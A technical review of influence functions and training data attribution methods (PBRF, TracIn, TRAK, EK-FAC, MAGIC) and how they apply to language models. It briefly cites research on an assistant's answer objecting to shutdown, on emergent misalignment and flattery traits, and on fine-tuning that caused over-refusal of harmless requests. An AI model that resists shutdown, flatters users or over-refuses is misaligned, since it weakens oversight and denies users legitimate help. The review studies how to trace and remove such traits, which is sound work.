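Subtracting the slope at ỹ makes D lowest when the output stays the same, even if the trained model predicted that example badly. For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, using D is equivalent to replacing the training labels with the trained model's own predictions.

The last two steps introduce approximation errors. Linearization error comes from replacing the PBRF with a straight-line approximation, and solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product inexactly.

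The example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows the effect of incomplete training. Suppose training stops at θ = 5, before it reaches the mean of 4. Removing the 10 and retraining fully gives θ = 2, a shift of −3, but finishing training with the 10 included would also have moved θ by −1. With no damping, the PBRF gives a shift of −1.67 and the influence formula gives −1.25. With damping of λ = 1, they give about −0.71 and −0.63. In both cases, the formula is fairly close to the PBRF, but neither is close to the shift from retraining.

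Neural networks showed the same pattern. The first three gaps were larger than the linearization and solver errors in all the types of network that Bae and colleagues tested, including a small language model. In logistic regression, all five were small. They also removed 20 random training images, one at a time, from networks trained on MNIST, and compared the influence estimates with the change in test loss under each procedure. The Pearson correlations were:

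| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron (MLP) | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The first two columns are very noisy. With 20 removals, correlations between about −0.44 and 0.44 can easily arise by chance. A few extreme values probably produced the −0.55 for the MLP (a plain network of fully connected layers), since the Spearman correlation for the same data was 0.01. The negative result therefore does not show that influence functions get the direction wrong. The agreement with the PBRF is much too strong to be chance, though LeNet's Spearman correlation with it was only 0.52.

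These results conflict with those of Basu and colleagues, who found that warm and cold starts produced similar parameters and similar correlations, and so used warm starts as the standard. Bae and colleagues found that the choice of start was one of the main sources of disagreement. They note that earlier tests used strong regularization or trained to convergence, which shrinks the warm-start and non-convergence gaps, so the two findings may both be right for the networks each group tested. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products (2025)* also lists the warm-start assumption and incomplete convergence as two large sources of error, and says that ensembling, which combines several trained models, can help with the first.

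The findings also conflict on depth. Basu and colleagues found that estimates got worse in deeper networks, but Bae and colleagues, who tested an MLP, saw no strong relationship between depth and any of the five components. Basu and colleagues measured correlations in test loss, while Bae and colleagues measured distances between outputs. Basu and colleagues also compared architectures that differ in much more than depth. It remains unclear whether depth itself makes the estimates worse.

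### When is the PBRF enough?

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions are not necessarily fragile, and that they accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people usually assume. Their results support this for the networks they tested. But the PBRF comes from modifying retraining until it resembles the influence calculation, so close agreement mostly shows that the calculation is numerically sound, and doesn't show that the PBRF is what a user wants to know. Increasing the damping λ reduces the linearization and solver errors but widens the proximity gap, so the estimate can match the PBRF better and retraining worse.

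The PBRF is a reasonable target for some purposes. Bae and colleagues report that it works for finding mislabelled examples, where a person checks the suspicious ones anyway. It also suits someone who wants to know which training examples the current model's prediction is most sensitive to when everything else is held nearly fixed.

It is much less useful for asking what would have happened if the developer had never collected an example. That question concerns a cold start, and the estimates in the table had no reliable relationship with cold-start results. The same problem affects a developer choosing which data to leave out of the next training run, or an attacker whose altered images must still work after retraining.

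### Attribution when training is random

Training the same network twice on the same data usually produces two different models, because the initialization and the order of the examples are random. All the comparisons above, however, treat retraining as if it had a single correct result. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) instead treats a trained model as one sample from a distribution of possible models, and defines an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed.

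They argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". Suppose removing an example raises the average test loss by 0.01, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. You would need about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. Comparing one run of each reveals almost nothing, and even a perfect estimate of the average effect would correlate poorly with differences measured that way. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that common attribution methods could approximate the distribution of models retrained without one example. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) also list reasons to question leave-one-out as a target, including its sensitivity to random retraining and its tendency to miss the effects of groups.

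Averaging over training runs can also hide important effects. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one training point whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. A method that measures only the average change would rank that point as unimportant.

They also derived influence functions without assuming convexity, by differentiating through training. In simplified form, each training step moves the parameters down the slope of the loss with step size η, while the example z has its weight reduced by ε:

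θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η[∇R(θₜ) − ε∇L(z, θₜ)]

Let rₜ be the rate at which θₜ changes with ε. Differentiating both sides at ε = 0 gives

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)rₜ + η∇L(z, θₜ)

where Hₜ is the Hessian at step t. If training settles at a minimum and r stops changing, then Hr = ∇L(z, θ), and so r = H⁻¹∇L(z, θ) when H has an inverse. This is the influence formula with its sign reversed, because z loses weight instead of gaining it. The recursion has the same form as LiSSA, except that the parameters also change from step to step.

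Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved a version of this result for training on random batches, in which the loss can have many minima. Several assumptions remain:

- The loss must be smooth, which strictly speaking excludes networks with rectified linear units.
- The step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate, and the parameters and their derivatives must stay bounded.
- Training must converge to a local minimum, and do so quickly enough once it is nearby. At a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction, r would be expected to grow without limit.
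- At the minimum, the gradient of z must have no component in directions where the training loss is completely flat. Otherwise r keeps growing in those directions.
- In all other directions, the curvature must not be arbitrarily close to zero.

Even then, r can keep a component in the flat directions that depends on the training run's history, and the influence formula omits it. In a regression task on concrete strength, this omission barely affected the predictions. The correlation between influence functions and differentiating through training reached about 90 per cent late in training, and was higher with smaller steps. The influence formula also follows from a second theorem, in which trained models are treated as samples concentrated where the training loss is lowest. This theorem doesn't require a unique minimum either, but it assumes that the loss on z is the same at every global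 minimum. Neither theorem covers training that stops well before a minimum.

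## What became of the method in training data attribution?

Later researchers kept Koh and Liang's central idea but changed how they computed each example's influence. Some dropped the Hessian, others approximated it with less computation, and since 2025 a few have differentiated through the whole training run.

### Two ways around the Hessian

TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, uses no Hessian. When training takes a step of size η on an example z, the loss on a test example falls by about η∇L(z_test, θ)·∇L(z, θ), because the step moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss on z. TracIn adds up these products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training, so it doesn't require training to have reached a minimum. But it counts every step at full size, even if later training undid most of that step's effect.

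TRAK, by Sung Min Park and colleagues (2023), treats the network's output as a linear function of the parameters near their trained values. The gradient of the output then serves as the features for each example, and the network becomes a kind of logistic regression, where the influence formula works well. Storing a gradient with millions of entries for every example would take too much memory, so TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shortens the gradients but roughly preserves their dot products. TRAK then averages over several trained models to estimate how a typical training run would respond to a change in the data.

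### EK-FAC and large language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models it had been applied to before were image models with 300 million. The main obstacle was the amount of computation the inverse-Hessian-vector product required, so they replaced LiSSA with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which other researchers had developed to speed up training.

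EK-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a relative of the Hessian that never has negative curvature. It works as follows:

1. Treat each layer of the network separately, ignoring any curvature that links different layers.
2. Within a layer, the gradient for each weight is the product of the activation that enters the weight and the gradient at the output it feeds. Assume that these two factors are independent. The layer's curvature then depends on just two small matrices, one for the activations and one for the output gradients. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its exact curvature matrix has a trillion entries, but the two small matrices have only a million each.
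3. Find the eigenvectors of both small matrices. Each pairing of an eigenvector from one with an eigenvector from the other gives a direction in the space of weights, which makes a million directions for this layer.
4. Measure the curvature along each direction as the average squared gradient in that direction. This is the eigenvalue correction, and it repairs some of the error from assuming independence.
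5. To multiply a gradient by the damped inverse, split it into its components along these directions, divide each component by its curvature plus λ, and put the components back together.

The first four steps are needed only once per model. The fifth takes a few matrix multiplications for each test gradient. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster. But they measured accuracy against the PBRF and did not examine how well the PBRF captures what happens in training.

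The influence patterns were more abstract in larger models. In one case, the researchers looked for the training text that most influenced an answer in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential sequences shared short strings with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning; one was about bishops in colonial America. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a scene from a novel in which a computer pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert. Larger models also showed more abstract patterns in mathematics, programming and influence between languages.

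Even in the large models, a training sequence had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. For example, if the prompt names a country and the completion names its capital, a sentence that mentions the capital first should have almost no influence.

Influence was also spread over many sequences, so typical outputs probably did not come from memorizing a few texts. These findings describe estimated influence, and nobody retrained a 52-billion-parameter model to check the estimates. Grosse and colleagues also searched only a fraction of the pretraining data, used only some of each model's layers, and left out the effects of fine-tuning.

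### Differentiating through training

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, computed the derivative exactly. They treated the whole training run as one long function that takes the weights of the training examples and returns the loss on a test example, then differentiated it by working backwards from the last step. For plain gradient descent, let aₜ be the rate at which the final test loss changes with the parameters at step t. The calculation starts from the test gradient at the end of training, step T, and applies

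aₜ = (I − ηHₜ)aₜ₊₁

where Hₜ is the Hessian of the training loss at step t. Each time an example z appears in training, it contributes −ηaₜ₊₁·∇L(z, θₜ) to its own influence. One backward pass gives the influence of every training example on one test loss. The pass needs the parameters from every step, which would take too much memory to store, so MAGIC saves some of them and recomputes the rest.

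TracIn leaves out the factor (I − ηHₜ), and the dataset 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows why the factor matters. Starting from θ = 0, three gradient steps of size 0.5 on the average loss move θ to 2, 3 and 3.5. The 10 contributes 1.25, 1 and 0.875 to θ in the three steps. Each step also halves what remains of the earlier contributions, because it moves θ halfway to the mean. The exact derivative includes this halving and predicts that removing the 10 would lower the final θ by 0.31 + 0.5 + 0.875, or about 1.69. The true decrease is 1.99. TracIn adds up the contributions at full size and gives 3.13.

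Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They retrained the model many times, each time leaving out a different random 1 per cent of the training data, and recorded the test loss. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual losses across these retrainings, averaged over test examples. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96 and earlier methods scored 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned by training a small set of added weights, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than random guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, while those of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude.

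All three methods predict the effect of removing a group of training examples by adding up first-order estimates for its members, but they compute those estimates differently. In these experiments, the first-order approach worked, and the older methods failed because they approximated the derivative poorly.

This result depended on retraining with the original initialization and order of examples, so the test concerned one particular model instead of the average over random training runs. That probably explains part of the gap with TRAK, which averages over models. Training also had to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights of the examples changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. One fix is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then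 cannot attribute anything to the data in those early steps. The predictions also got worse as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20 per cent, the most they tried.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found larger errors in a related method that also follows the training path. They used it to predict the effect of leaving one example out of a single training step. Earlier versions assumed plain gradient descent, although most modern models are trained with the AdamW optimizer. Accounting for AdamW improved the estimates in every setting they tested, but for a small image network the Spearman correlation still fell from 0.79 at a low learning rate to 0.09 at a rate 100 times higher. Errors also grew with the amount of training left after the omitted example. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the first-order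 approximation, although the efficient method they built on also approximates the Hessian. Given these results, it is risky to assume that MAGIC would be as accurate in long training runs with high learning rates.

### The cost of many queries

For each test example, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single test image on CIFAR-10, it took about 15 minutes on one graphics card, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC's compute grows in proportion to the number of test examples, while theirs barely grows. Tracing one answer through a language model's entire pretraining would take as much compute as several pretraining runs.

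Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to share computation between queries. A backward pass can start from any weighted mixture of test gradients and returns the same mixture of their influence scores. They ran a limited number of passes on carefully chosen mixtures, then estimated each test example's scores from the results. Each backward pass also needed a forward pass to work out how much of each mixture belonged to each test example.

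Using fewer passes greatly reduced accuracy. With 500 test images from CIFAR-10, 50 passes gave an LDS of 0.34 and 100 passes gave 0.45, compared with 0.91 for all 500. For a language model fine-tuned on simple stories, the corresponding scores were 0.39, 0.55 and 0.995. Choosing better mixtures would not help much, since the LDS on CIFAR-10 reached only 0.39 even when Chen and colleagues used the full set of exact scores to pick the best 50. The influence scores of different test images seem to have too little in common for 50 passes to capture them.

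### Do the top-ranked examples make sense?

Retraining a large language model hundreds of times usually takes too much compute, so many researchers check whether the top-ranked training examples are of the expected kind. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama2-7b, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20 harmful examples mixed with ordinary ones. They then checked how often the top-ranked training example for a harmful answer from the fine-tuned model was one of those 20. They compared influence functions with a much simpler method, which ranks training examples by how closely the model's internal representations of them match its representation of the test example.

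| Harmful share of the data | Random choice | LiSSA | Comparing representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 | 50% | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| 20 of 80 | 25% | 40.8% | 97.5% |
| 20 of 250 | 8% | 0.3% | 97.7% |

In the last row, LiSSA did far worse than chance, so something was systematically pushing ordinary examples to the top of the ranking. A few examples with very large gradients can dominate an influence ranking, so some later researchers divide each score by the size of that training example's gradient. On a second model, Mistral-7b, LiSSA found a harmful example 21.2 per cent of the time with the same mix of data.

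Li and colleagues suggest three causes. The first is that damping outweighed the Hessian, leaving little more than a dot product of gradients. Their results support this, since LiSSA and a method with no Hessian had nearly the same scores. The second is uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. The third and most fundamental is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not match changes in behaviour. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far, but only the harmful kind made the model comply with dangerous requests. However, the influence formula multiplies the shift in parameters by the test gradient, so two shifts of equal size can have very different predicted effects.

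The test also assumes that the most influential examples belong to the same category as the test example. This is reasonable for the harmful data as a group, because fine-tuning on ordinary examples alone left the model safe. It is more doubtful in another of Li and colleagues' tasks, where they expected the most influential examples for a sentence to express the same emotion. A classifier also learns the boundaries between emotions from examples of other emotions, just as pictures of dogs helped Koh and Liang's model recognize a fish. A method that ranks by similarity therefore has an advantage in this test even if similar examples don't have the most effect. Still, when Li and colleagues fine-tuned models only on the examples each method selected, the similarity method's selections gave better results on two of three tasks.

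Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared rankings based on gradients with rankings based on internal representations and found little agreement across seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. They conclude that the two kinds of method capture different notions of influence.

### Removing a known property

Sindlinger and colleagues built a stronger ground truth by removing from the training data every sentence they could find that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then training a second model on the rest. They kept only the test cases that the full model got right and the second model got wrong, because the removed sentences were probably responsible for those correct answers. For each case, they ranked training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct sentence than an incorrect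 version of it.

The results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten most influential examples had the target pattern. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was 30 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for simple word matching. The figure for facts was at most 35 per cent. The models were about the size of GPT-2, and each was trained only once.

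Many of the other top-ranked examples were indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it may help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". For facts from Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top ten examples mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. Removing the sentences that mention both had lowered overall accuracy on facts by only about three points, so the models were evidently learning many facts from other text.

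Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested whether such indirect examples matter. They studied 15 grammatical patterns in five small language models trained on Wikipedia. For each pattern, they used EK-FAC to find the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain it, about 2.5 per cent of the data, and retrained the models without them. For every pattern and model, this lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and vocabulary did, with a median difference of 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences selected for a different pattern lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points, so the selected sentences were not just useful for grammar in general.

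This is good evidence that "same category" is too narrow a standard, and that a ranking can look wrong to a reader and still identify data that matters. It also shows that influence estimates can guide the removal of large groups of training examples for small models trained from scratch. It doesn't account for the poor results on harmful data, where the harmful examples were responsible and LiSSA still ranked ordinary examples above them.

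### Finding the data behind an unwanted trait

Developers would like to use attribution to find, and then remove or change, the training data that gives a model an unwanted trait. This is difficult partly because a test loss covers everything in an answer. If a model recommends violent revenge and also mentions identity checks and privacy law, influence functions may turn up training examples about law.

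Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the test loss with a measure of the trait itself. Researchers can often find a direction v in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait such as being "evil" or flattering the user. If a(x, θ) stands for the activations on a test input x, the influence of a training example z becomes

I_v(z) = ∇[v·a(x, θ)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

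They tested this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned two models on four datasets, each half harmless, then removed the examples with the highest scores and retrained. Another language model rated how "evil" the answers were. Ordinary influence functions reduced the trait, but Concept Influence reduced it more on all four datasets. Training only on the 10 to 20 per cent of examples with the highest scores could produce a worse model than training on everything.

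A method that uses no gradients did best on real chat data. It scores each training example by how strongly its activations point along v, and it was about 20 times faster than using gradients. A model trained on only the safest 5 per cent of the examples by this score followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them, and its "evil" rating was 0.8 instead of 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. Both ratings are very low, so this was a mild test. The faster method sometimes failed completely on a dataset of mathematical mistakes, where the harmful examples do not look evil. Gradients seem worth the extra computation in such cases, because they can link a trait to data that doesn't resemble it.

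Even when a method finds the right examples, removing them may not help. In Luo and colleagues' experiments on unanswerable questions, rewriting answers worked much better than deleting examples or doubling their weight, and varying the weight further had no consistent effect. When they repeated the comparison on refusing dangerous requests, rewriting the selected examples' answers as refusals raised a model's score on one safety benchmark from 0.79 to 0.88, whereas deleting or upweighting examples barely changed it. But the rewriting also made the model refuse too often, and its score on a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

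Rewriting a training example changes the example's gradient, so a successful rewrite doesn't confirm the predicted effect of changing its weight. It does show that influence scores can be used to find good examples to change, even when that prediction fails.

In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a July 2026 post, Rosser and Lee also found that removing data often did little. They tried many standard attribution methods on the fine-tuning data of OLMo, an open language model, to reduce habits such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid, but most of these habits barely changed. The contrast with emergent misalignment may come from the data. In Kowal and colleagues' datasets, half the examples were bad, and these were the main source of the trait. In an ordinary fine-tuning set, thousands of other examples, or pretraining, may also support a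 habit, so it can survive the removal of the examples that show it most clearly.
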